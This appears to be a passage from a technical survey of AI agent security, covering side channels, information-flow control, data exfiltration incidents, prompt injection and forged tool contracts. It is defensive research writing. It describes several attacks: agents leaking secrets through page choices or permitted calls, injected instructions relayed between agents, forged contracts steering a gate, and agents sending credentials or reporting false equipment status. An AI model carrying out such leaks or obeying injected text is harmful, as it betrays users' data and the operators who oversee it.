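The help-page agent fails because the outsider sees page 3 in one run and page 5 in the other. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a policy that applies to a system's set of possible runs as a whole a hyperproperty. They also show that removing some of those runs can create a leak. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. An observer who sees a 1 cannot tell whether it came from the secret bit. Without the first two options, every output is the secret bit.

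A gate works by removing some of an agent's possible runs, and this can itself create a leak. Suppose an agent opens a help page at random for every customer, so the choice of page reveals nothing about the customer. If the contract then forbids page 5 for customers under investigation, anyone who sees a request for page 5 can tell that the customer is not under investigation.

A language model can, by chance, respond to the same input with different actions, so the definition has to compare probabilities rather than single runs. An outsider should be just as likely to see a given pattern whatever the secret is. *PACE* (2026), a defence that acts at the boundary between an agent and its tools, uses this probabilistic version as a yardstick but does not claim to meet it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) treats agent guardrails as execution monitors of the kind Schneider studied, with the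 same limits.

### Stricter rules and what they cost

Schneider's theorem shows that a monitor cannot enforce exactly the absence of information flow, but he pointed out that it can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees this absence. His example is a rule that forbids sending any message after reading a file. It works because the agent can send messages only before it reads the file, when it has no secret to send. The "no_egress" marking in ContractWarden applies this kind of rule by cutting off a program's network access once it reads a marked file.

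Such a rule also blocks many harmless actions. A customer-service agent has to read an order and then answer the customer, so under Schneider's example it could not answer even the first complaint. The extreme case is a policy that leaks nothing because it allows no runs at all. The rule also protects only what the agent learns from the file. If the secret was in the agent's instructions, the agent can signal it before reading anything.

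A gate that can change actions has a less restrictive option. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of guardrails for agents, notes that monitors are more powerful than Schneider's if they can suppress actions and insert them again later. The gate could open all eight help pages in the same order for every complaint and let the agent read whichever it needs from local copies. The website's owner would then see the same eight requests every time. This is Lampson's masking, and it takes eight requests instead of one.

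Some signals are outside a gate's control. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can refuse a request, but it can't make an agent send one, and an outsider may learn something from the agent's silence.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further than most contract-level controls by tracking where data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to carry out the task. A second model, with no access to tools, handles untrusted material such as emails and web pages. The software that runs the program records which data each value depends on and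 checks a security policy before every tool call. For example, a policy might block an email that would send private data to someone not entitled to read it.

The model that writes the program never sees the email, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

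The design still allows side channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs. Suppose the program opens page 3 if the customer is under investigation and page 5 otherwise. Both branches were in the original plan, and both page addresses are constants that contain no private data, so a policy that considers only where the arguments came from would allow either request. But the choice of page reveals whether the customer is under investigation. A loop can leak information in the same way, since a program that opens an outside page once for every unpaid invoice reveals how many there are.

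CaMeL's strict mode reduces these leaks by treating every step inside a branch or loop as dependent on the condition or data that controls it. A policy can then block the agent from opening page 3 because that choice depended on the fraud investigation. The same policy would also block many outside calls that a useful agent needs to make, because whether those calls happen depends on private data.

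The guarantee is also harder to keep with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, another sends notifications and a third coordinates them, each protected by CaMeL. An instruction hidden in the database reached the notification agent in a message from the coordinator. The notification agent treated the message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. In a wider test with five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with a version that keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data apart when agents communicate. These tests ran without data policies and counted attacks that hijack an agent's actions, so information may still have leaked through the choice of branch even when no attacks succeeded.

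### What encrypted traffic reveals

Some side channels exist even when no agent is dishonest. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that encryption hides the contents of network traffic but leaves the timing, size, direction and frequency of packets visible. Chatbots usually send their answers a few characters at a time, so packet sizes vary with word length.

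In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the network could tell what a user was asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to pick out the sensitive topic and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

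For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds and how many of its alarms are correct. McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a network where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. They projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

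That projection is fragile. If the test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, it had about 2,343 of them. One false alarm among these corresponds to 10,000 / 2,343 ≈ 4.27 false alarms for every target conversation on the imagined network. An observer who finds half of the targets would then be right about only 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5 percent of the conversations flagged, which is the figure reported for four of the models at that detection rate. A single error in the test thus lowers the result from 100 percent to 10.5 percent, and a test of that size cannot establish how rare errors are. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

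Adding random text to each packet, sending words in batches and injecting fake packets each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the main comparison, though batching worked much better on most other models. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the measurements, while some other providers declined to. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, though better classifiers could restore it.

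A contract-level control does not affect this leak, because the observer reads the traffic between the user and the model, which exists even if the agent never proposes an action.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the method to teams of agents. From the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, a classifier could tell which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, such as contract analysis or bug fixing, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The conditions favoured the observer, who knew the ten possibilities in advance, had labelled examples of each and could tell where every run began and ended. All the agents also used the same small model on the researchers' own server. The classifier identified only the general kind of task. That might matter to a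 company whose agents suddenly begin reviewing merger contracts, but it does not reveal the other party's name.

### What a website learns from an agent's choices

Liang and colleagues obtained much finer detail by exploiting the choice channel, the most accurate of the six they measured. Their attack, SNOOP, relies on a link placed on a page the agent visits during its normal work. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers references on different subjects. The agent opens the one that suits its task, and the site responds with narrower options. Each request is an ordinary page visit and carries no private text.

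The researchers tested four agents with three models each on 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of longer conversations. SNOOP reconstructed the concepts in the users' private questions with an average F1 score of 0.89 on the forum questions and 0.79 on the conversations. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the attacker recovers most of the true concepts and adds few false ones. In one configuration, replacing the agent's real choices with random ones lowered the score on the forum questions from 0.81 to 0.10, which confirms that the information came from the choices.

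The researchers then added four existing defences, including information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. None lowered the score by more than 0.03. Direct instructions to the agents to send out private data succeeded in only 0.38 percent of attempts, but the agents' choices gave away much of the same information.

These results probably overstate the danger to a typical agent. The researchers placed their link on about 2,600 pages that agents had visited in trial runs, whereas a real attacker would have to get a link onto the right page without knowing which page that was. The scores also exclude the 6 percent of forum questions and 17 percent of conversation turns in which the agent never followed the link to a usable choice.

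An agent that leaks information by accident also does so unreliably. With four options, the attacker read the choice correctly 93.8 percent of the time, which the capacity formula converts to about 1.6 bits. With 16 options, accuracy fell to 50 percent and capacity to about 1.0 bit, because the agent had more trouble picking the option the attacker expected. A hijacked agent that deliberately follows a code would avoid this problem, because it could pick exactly the page that stands for the next few bits, whatever the page is about.

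Liang and colleagues also built a masking defence that downloads everything an outside page links to, lets the agent choose from local copies, and mixes any later requests with random ones. It lowered SNOOP's score on the forum questions from 0.89 to 0.39, but required 4.3 times as many page requests and about 30 percent more model time. The attacker still recovered 91 percent of the true concepts, though mixed with many false ones. Someone who already knew a little about the user might be able to tell the true ones from the false.

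### How much the threat matters

Side channels are too slow to matter much for bulk theft. At 3 bits a call, sending one megabyte takes about 2.7 million calls, whereas the attacker with a stolen Drift token exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The evidence for side channels comes from researchers' own tests, while the Drift thefts and the malicious postmark-mcp package were real attacks that used simpler methods. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), watching encrypted traffic requires access to the network path and separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and it yields only a probable answer.

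An attacker who has hijacked an agent will usually try an open route first, such as putting text in the agent's reply. This worked for some of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues replayed. Money spent on fixed formats and padded traffic is mostly wasted until the operator has closed such routes.

The ranking changes when the secret is small and valuable, because even a slow leak can expose all of it. An agent can send out a 128-bit key in 43 permitted calls, and whoever receives it can then act without the gate. The gate's log would contain 43 approvals and no sign of theft. If the secret is a single fact, such as whether a company is about to be sold, one bit reveals it, so no limit on capacity is low enough. Operators with such secrets do better to keep them from any agent that can contact outsiders than to try to measure leaks. For most other operators, capping read-only calls to outside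 sites has little downside and slows the larger leaks.

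## Data exfiltration through permitted actions

Data exfiltration is the movement of protected data to someone not entitled to it. It can happen in several ways. The Drift attackers used stolen tokens, the postmark-mcp tool itself copied emails, and a side channel can encode a key in a choice of web pages. An agent can also exfiltrate data through a sequence of ordinary calls, each of which the gate reads correctly and the contract allows.

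*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through permitted actions: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. A customer-service agent needs all three, because it looks up accounts, reads complaints and sends replies. A contract's author could approve each ability for good reasons and still create the dangerous combination.

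### A leak at AAI's prices

Suppose hidden instructions in a complaint lead an agent to email the customer table to a stranger. Under AAI, reading the table carries no toll, and neither does drafting the email, which Chen classes as an additive write. Sending the email is an external commitment and needs a reserve. Chen's earlier contract set the reserve for a generic external commitment at 230 units. If the same figure applies here, a budget of 500 covers two such emails.

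AAI's classes don't depend on a message's content, so an email with one delivery date and an email with 10,000 home addresses fall into the same class. A loss estimator could assign a higher loss to the second, but Chen leaves the question of how to value privacy losses to future work. In his refund simulator, AAI also released external commitments at lower budgets than large refunds. An operator who raises the budget until large refunds go through may therefore have released outgoing email too.

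Some leaks would not need a reserve. Fetching an outside web page changes no stored data and binds no third party, so it is a read by Chen's definitions. But the page's address can contain a customer's details, and whoever runs the website receives them with the request.

A privacy reviewer can examine AAI's separate read budget, but Chen does not specify what AAI does when that budget runs out. His stress tests measure economic exposure, so they do not cover disclosure.

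AAI's guarantee can hold even if the whole customer table, with its 10,000 addresses, leaks, because the loss measure does not count disclosure.

Adding disclosure to the measure would be difficult. AAI's running total works for refunds because ten payments of $50 add up to $500, but the harm from disclosing personal data doesn't add up this way. A postcode, a birth date and a job title may each reveal little, but together they can identify one person. Leaking the same record twice to the same recipient may do little more harm than leaking it once. A sound estimate of the harm would depend on what the recipient already knows, which the gate cannot observe.

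Chen excludes only "full" security against data exfiltration, since AAI may stop some leaks by chance. But the operator cannot tell in advance which leaks it will stop, because the budget determines which emails a human sees, regardless of the data they contain.

### When an approved service also works for the attacker

Many operators only let an agent send data to approved destinations. This blocks a direct upload to an attacker's server, but it fails when an approved service can forward data to the attacker or store it in the attacker's account.

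EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The company Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025. In it, an outsider's email contained hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The employee's application loaded the image automatically.

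A rule in the application allowed images only from approved domains. The image request satisfied this rule because it went to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address on the application's behalf (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The employer cared about who received its files, but the rule controlled only where the application connected.

Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known use of the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

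Ng and colleagues include EchoLeak among the failures that a runtime mechanism should have blocked. The attack got past three that Copilot already had: a classifier for malicious instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and the rule about image domains. A gate on tool calls might not have stopped it either, because the data left when the application displayed an answer, without Copilot having to propose sending anything. Ng and colleagues define a harness more broadly, to include output filters. Such a harness could cover this case, but only if a filter recognises confidential data or blocks every automatic outside request.

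An operator can also miss a leak by monitoring the wrong place. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have found no trace. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

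Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved domains. One of these domains hosts Anthropic's programming interface, which the product needs to work. In January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported a demonstration by the security company Prompt Armor. In it, a malicious file supplied hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account.

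Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* confirms the flaw. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's domain. The rule worked as written, but the user still lost control of the files. Keeping credentials away from the agent would not have prevented this, because the attacker supplied the credential used for the upload.

Anthropic now treats each domain on such a list as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the domain offers. It added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that session. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

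This repair required detailed knowledge of one service. An operator who approves a code-hosting site, a document store and an email provider needs a separate rule for each, because each identifies recipients differently.

### How ContractWarden's mark spreads

Destination rules do not check which data a request carries. Information-flow control tracks this by passing the label on a piece of data to whatever a program derives from it. ContractWarden, the Linux system by Cui and colleagues, applies this to files. Before a task starts, a human can choose one of three settings for a file. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" stops the task from opening, changing, renaming or deleting the file, and "no_egress" lets a program read the file, but the program then loses network access.

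Cui and colleagues track the "no_egress" setting with one bit. Let E(x) = 1 mean that a program or file x carries the no-egress mark. The kernel updates the bit as follows:

- When a program starts another: E(child) ← E(child) or E(parent)
- When a program opens a file for writing: E(file) ← E(file) or E(program)
- When a program opens a file for reading: E(program) ← E(program) or E(file)

An "or" can turn 0 into 1 but never 1 into 0, so the mark spreads and is not removed. If a script reads a marked customer list and writes a summary, the summary becomes marked. A mail program that reads the summary also becomes marked, and the kernel blocks its connection. Renaming the summary does not remove the mark. The kernel also checks each attempt to send, so a connection that the program opened before it read the file stops working.

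Cui and colleagues ran 19 tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. The tests covered indirect routes between programs, connections opened in advance, and faulty set-ups that must prevent the task from starting. One test confirmed that the system protects files in a directory tree only down to a fixed depth, by checking that protection ends one level below it.

These results support the claim that the prototype follows its rules on the routes tested. Cui and colleagues derived the tests from their own threat model, so any route they overlooked would not have been tested. Thirty repetitions could also miss rare timing faults. A fault with a 10 percent chance of appearing in each run has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

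The overhead on three file-heavy workloads was 12 to 13 percent in a virtual machine and 36 to 62 percent on a physical one. The physical machine did the same work much faster, so the checks took a larger share of the time. In a separate test, a million cycles of opening, reading and closing a file took roughly a quarter of a second longer in total, whether or not the file was protected. The overhead might barely slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model, but Cui and colleagues did not test realistic agent workloads.

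ContractWarden does not protect files that nobody listed, and it cannot correct a human who chose "allow" by mistake. It marks files and directories, so a customer record that arrives over the network from a remote database would not carry a mark. Cui and colleagues also exclude some channels between programs, machines whose kernel an attacker controls, and implicit flows, in which a program's behaviour reveals data that it never copies. For example, a marked program can exit with a status code that depends on a secret. Its parent program can read that code without becoming marked, because a mark does not pass from child to parent on exit.

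### FIDES and the recipients of data

Microsoft's FIDES can permit a transfer to one person and refuse the same transfer to another. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the labels apply to messages, tool results and arguments inside the agent's own loop. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

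readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that FIDES can check before a tool call. The first permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and its arguments, came from trusted data. The second, a confidentiality policy, permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. An attacker who has misled the agent might still make it send a message that the confidentiality policy permits, but the data could only go to people already allowed to read it.

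Under strict labelling, once a simple agent reads one untrusted email, everything it then decides counts as untrusted, and it can no longer act. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. If the user wants a summary sent to a manager, a separate model without tools reads the email and writes the summary, which the main model passes along without reading. A policy can then require that the decision to send and the recipient be trusted, but accept an untrusted message body.

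Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark Xiao and colleagues also used. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the suite. Practical attacks still worked when the policy checks were off, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

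The gains of 8 and 16 percent measure how much legitimate work FIDES recovers when strict policies apply. They do not show that information-flow control makes an unprotected agent more capable. Both models are old, and current ones may handle the variables better. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which protects against direct copying of data but not against what an observer can infer from the order or timing of the agent's calls. Costa and colleagues consider the stronger property, non-interference, too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

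FIDES also assumes that the user's own messages are trustworthy. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into the coding agent Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. FIDES would have labelled the instruction as trusted because it came from the user, so the integrity policy would have allowed the transfer. The confidentiality policy could still have blocked it if someone had labelled the credentials file correctly.

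The published rules of the three systems lead to different results for the same customer record:

| Attempted transfer | AAI | ContractWarden, with the record in a "no_egress" file | FIDES, with both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the customer it describes | Sent if the reserve fits | Refused | Sent if the request is trusted and the customer is a permitted reader |
| Email to a stranger | Sent if the reserve fits | Refused | Refused |
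| Upload to an attacker's account at an approved service | Sent if the reserve fits | Refused | Refused only if the policy identifies the account's owner |

FIDES could fail the way Cowork did in the last case. If its policy assumes that only the user's company can read what is at an approved domain, the data will reach the attacker even though the labels are correct.

### Deciding when data may leave

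ContractWarden has no list of exempt destinations, so it would stop a customer-service agent from sending customers even their own data. If the agent's own program reads a file marked "no_egress" and its language model runs in the cloud, the program can no longer contact the model. The agent could start a second program to process the file, but reading that program's output through a tracked channel would spread the mark back to the agent.

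The kernel also treats permission to write to a file as if the program had written secret data there, so it can block transfers that contain no secret. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how much legitimate work it would prevent.

FIDES's reader lists avoid many unnecessary refusals, but they can become too short. Suppose each customer's record lists that customer and the staff as readers. Only the staff are on every list, so only they may read an average delivery time based on 1,000 records, even though the average probably reveals nothing important about any one customer. Sending it to a customer requires declassification, a deliberate decision to lift a restriction on data.

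A program cannot decide whether to declassify a result from the label alone, because the label records where the data came from, not how much the result reveals. The agent cannot safely decide either, since a misled agent could call the whole customer table harmless. Cui and colleagues therefore leave declassification to a trusted mechanism outside the task, such as a verified transformation or an independent approval. Their prototype does not include such a mechanism.

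Human approval is the simplest such mechanism. *Flowsh* (2026), an information-flow system for agents' shell commands, holds back file changes until it has checked them and sends violations to the surrounding software's approval process. Its labels stay on files between sessions, so an agent cannot escape a restriction by starting a new session. But Anthropic found that users accepted about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the acceptance rate does not show how many approvals were mistakes.

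People would be more likely to check each permission prompt properly if there were fewer of them. Anthropic reduced prompts by 84 percent by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox with no network access by default. An operator could let an agent process private data without interruption and require a person's approval only before the agent sends the data out.

Costa and colleagues offer an automatic alternative based on how much information an answer can carry. FIDES can force the separate model to answer a question about hidden data with "yes" or "no", or with one item from a fixed list, and a policy can release such answers while holding back free text. As with the choice of help pages, limiting each answer does not limit the total information released, so the policy would also have to count the answers.

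*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "controlled continuation" for ways to finish a task after a flow rule has blocked it. For routine replies, an operator could write a small release program that fills a fixed template with an order number and a delivery date, and sends it only to the address already on the order. People could read and check the whole program. An unusual complaint would still need a free-text reply, which someone would have to read before it went out.

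## Prompt injection, forged contracts and permitted harm

Several of the leaks described above began with hidden instructions in an email or a file. This is prompt injection, in which hostile text that an agent reads changes what it proposes. Prompt injection is hard to classify as covered or excluded, because the same text can lead to an action that the gate refuses, allows or never checks. Forged contracts and permitted harm are also hard to classify. A forged contract makes the gate decide correctly on false information, while permitted harm occurs when the contract itself allows something harmful.

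### What AAI and PoE promise about injection

Chen describes AAI's protection against prompt injection as partial. An injected proposal for a $500 refund becomes a draft, like any other proposal. The protection ends if the injection leads to capability tokens that the gate did not issue. The model cannot sign a token in Chen's design, so this would take a second weakness, such as a signing key that the agent's shell can read, and would be a credential compromise.

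When injected refunds fit the budget, AAI limits only their amount. A budget of 500 units covers at most about $383 in refunds to one customer per period, whoever prompted them. An attacker with ten customer accounts could collect about $3,830 if each account has its own budget. An attacker who kept to $50 per account would use none of the budget.

Rhodes and Kang assume that an attacker may control the planner, the component that proposes actions. PoE does not prevent this, but it limits a corrupted planner to what its contract allows. In their example, an agent must look up a share's performance over two weeks. The planner requests four families of permissions, which the system resolves into 13 specific ones, and the task uses two of them. If the planner tries to place an order with a broker, the gate blocks it. A hijacked planner can still use the other 11 permissions, so the contract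 restricts it less when it grants more permissions than the task needs.

### The case that confinement is enough

The share lookup illustrates the best argument for confinement. Injected text cannot add the broker order to the contract, so the protection holds even if every attempt to keep the model honest fails.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested this argument on 13 tasks, some involving industrial equipment. Their strictest gate, a task-bound monitor, allows only the actions that the user's request calls for and restricts where confidential data may go. In a simulation, they assumed a model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack they had. Every attack episode ended in a severe action when the defences only warned the model or filtered its input, but none did with the task-bound monitor.

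They also ran two real models, with 156 attack episodes for each defence. The table shows how often the attacker's goal was carried out.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% |
| Monitor, marking and detector together | 0% | 0% |

On the larger model, the detector did better than the monitor. But the attacks used fixed texts, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would do against an attacker who keeps rewriting a message until the detector misses it. Using the detector and monitor together stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller model then completed only 44 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 71 percent under the monitor alone. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may follow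 injected instructions less often. The monitor would then intervene less often, but it would still allow the same actions.

### The case that it is not

All 12 attacks that got past the monitor on the larger model involved the same task, writing a report on the pressure in a piece of equipment. Each task had 12 attack episodes, so this attack succeeded every time. The injected text made the agent report a false status. The contract had to allow the report because writing it was the agent's job, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that stricter checks on a call's arguments cannot remove this kind of attack. An engineer who believes the report may leave dangerous equipment running.

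The absence of severe actions in the simulation also depends on how Aljumaily and colleagues rated harm. They scored each tool regardless of content, so writing any file scores 3 out of 10 and changing any equipment setting scores 9. Under the monitor, the fully hijacked model still did something unauthorised in 23.1 percent of episodes. The average harm was 0.69 over all episodes, or about 3 for each episode with an unauthorised action (0.69 / 0.231). If each of those episodes had scored 9, the overall average would have been about 2.1, and all 23.1 percent would have counted as severe.

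One suggested safeguard is to have a human review even low-rated actions once an agent has read untrusted text. In the simulation, this lowered average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but the reviewer's error rates were assumed. Review without a monitor failed because the hijacked agent could keep asking for approval. A reviewer who misses one bad request in ten has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of approving at least one of 20. A fixed limit on requests per task reduces this risk.

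Agents are harder to confine on longer tasks. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a new contract for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything else. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. Even when the agent was fully hijacked, these contracts ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo. They ruled out 62 to 85 percent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks.

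Confinement is therefore enough only if the operator could tolerate the worst action the contract allows. Otherwise, the operator also needs defences that make hijacking less likely, even if they are imperfect.

### Hiding tools from the agent

Another way to confine an agent is to hide dangerous tools from it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which selects the tools the model can see at each step. RACG uses a contract for each tool that lists the facts the tool needs before it can run (preconditions), the facts it produces (effects), its cost, its risk level and any authorisation it requires.

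RACG searches for the sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal with the lowest score:

score = total cost + λ × total risk

Each tool counts as 1, and low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. The default λ is 2. RACG then shows the model the next tool in the sequence, but withholds a medium- or high-risk tool until its authorisation is among the current facts.

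To summarise an email, an agent has to search for it, read it and write the summary. That sequence doesn't include the tool for sending email, so the model never receives the tool and cannot carry out a hidden instruction to forward the message. If the user asks for a reply, the tool becomes available only after an earlier step has confirmed the recipient.

In tests on seven commercial and open models, the injected dangerous call succeeded in 25 percent of trials when the system used only the path search, and in none when it also checked authorisation. In a separate test with a simulated agent, the success rate was again 25 percent when attackers could forge the authorisation facts. The 25 percent figure reflects the test's design, since 20 of its 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut.

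Iyer and Babu state that RACG does not stop misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, or bad arguments passed to that tool. *SPA*, another 2026 paper on agent security, gives an example of the second problem, in which an agent follows exactly the steps the user intended but still sends a transfer to a bank account the attacker chose.

### When a tool's contract is false

RACG has no information beyond what the tools' contracts state. Iyer and Babu (2026) argue in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* that it therefore moves the need for trust from the model to those contracts. An attacker who can alter a contract can cause RACG to make a wrong decision without tampering with its software or manipulating the model.

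An attacker could rewrite the email-sending tool's contract to state that the tool can run immediately, produces a finished summary and carries low risk. The legitimate sequence of three low-risk tools scores 3, but the forged tool reaches the goal alone and scores 1. RACG therefore shows the forged tool to the model, and a hijacked model calls it. Raising λ does not help, because the false contract sets the risk to zero. In the tests, the attack worked at every λ setting from 0 to 100.

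A false risk label does much less damage because RACG considers authorisation only after choosing a path. If a task does not lead to the email-sending tool, calling that tool harmless will not make it appear. Iyer and Babu falsified one part of the contract at a time, and then preconditions and effects together:

| False information | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | 100% |
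| Risk label only | 25% |
| Authorisation requirement only | 25% |
| Preconditions only | 0% |
| Effects only | 0% |

An attacker who falsifies only a tool's effects fails because the tool still cannot run at the start, and one who falsifies only its preconditions fails because the tool still does not lead to the goal. An operator with limited time should therefore verify tools' preconditions and effects before checking their risk labels.

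AAI also depends on accurate descriptions of effects. It classifies an action by the tool's typed specification, so a deletion described as adding data would count as a pre-approved additive write and need no reserve. The strengthened version of Chen's contract avoids this problem for the raw SQL commands in his tests by reading the command itself.

A tool's description can be wrong even if no attacker has tampered with it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a mismatch between description and code may come from documentation drift or incomplete disclosure. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8 percent of tools in a random sample of public MCP servers omitted the optional safety annotations, so an operator who wants a gate to use these annotations will often have to write them.

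### ContractGuard

Iyer and Babu propose ContractGuard, which checks tool contracts before RACG reads them. It relies on a trusted reference copy of every contract and adds three checks:

- **Signed provenance:** If a contract lacks a trusted signature, ContractGuard replaces it with the reference copy, or removes the tool if no copy exists.
- **Typed attestation:** It compares the preconditions, effects, risk label and authorisation requirement with the reference copy, and restores any that differ.
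- **Runtime verification:** After a tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract did not declare, before that effect can enter the facts RACG uses.

The first check stops a forged contract from an unknown signer, but not a properly signed contract that gives a tool too much authority. The second check also stops such a contract, but not a tool that has an accurate contract but behaves differently when it runs. The third check prevents that tool from creating a false authorisation that would unlock another tool.

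To test the three checks together, Iyer and Babu listed every attack their model allows. The attacker chooses between two signers, decides whether to falsify each of four fields, picks one of four ways to forge an authorisation, and injects the instruction at one of two moments. That makes 2 × 2⁴ × 4 × 2 = 256 combinations for each tool, or 2,048 for the eight dangerous tools. The attacker succeeded on seven tools when there were no checks or only the first one or two, and on none when all three were in place. Iyer and Babu did not count reaching the eighth tool, which transfers money, as a successful attack because its task could legitimately authorise the transfer.

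The search was exhaustive only over these choices, and the final result largely follows from the design, because ContractGuard overwrites every field the attacker can falsify. The search was most useful for finding a mistake in an earlier version, which missed an attacker who kept the trusted signature and deleted a tool's authorisation requirement. Iyer and Babu widened the second check as a result.

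The researchers then repeated two of the attacks with Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Amazon Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. Each model faced 24 trials per attack and setting. Without ContractGuard, the false contract succeeded in 100 percent of trials and the undeclared effect in 88 percent, or seven of eight tools. With all three checks, both rates were zero for every model. The identical scores reflect the gate more than the models, because RACG shows a model only the next tool in its path and leaves it little else to call.

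All of this assumes that nobody can forge a trusted signature or alter the reference copies. If an attacker replaces a copy, ContractGuard will overwrite correct values with the attacker's. A signed registry still helps an operator who uses tools from many suppliers, because one registry is easier to protect than every supplier's description. But a signature only shows who approved a description, so if the registry owner signs an outdated contract, its errors become part of the trusted reference.

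Runtime verification cannot fully correct such errors because it runs after the tool has finished. It can keep an undeclared authorisation out of later decisions, but it cannot recall an email the tool has already sent. It also examines only the tool's output, so it would have missed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp if the server had reported an ordinary success.

### Permitted harm and the quality of contracts

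A contract can be authentic and accurate and still permit harm, and PoE would then certify the harmful run as valid. Rhodes and Kang leave writing, reviewing and revoking contracts to others. Because PoE's certificate can authorise the next step in a workflow, a harmful but valid run may allow later steps to proceed. Revoking the contract later does not invalidate the earlier run, although an operator can stop accepting that run's certificate.

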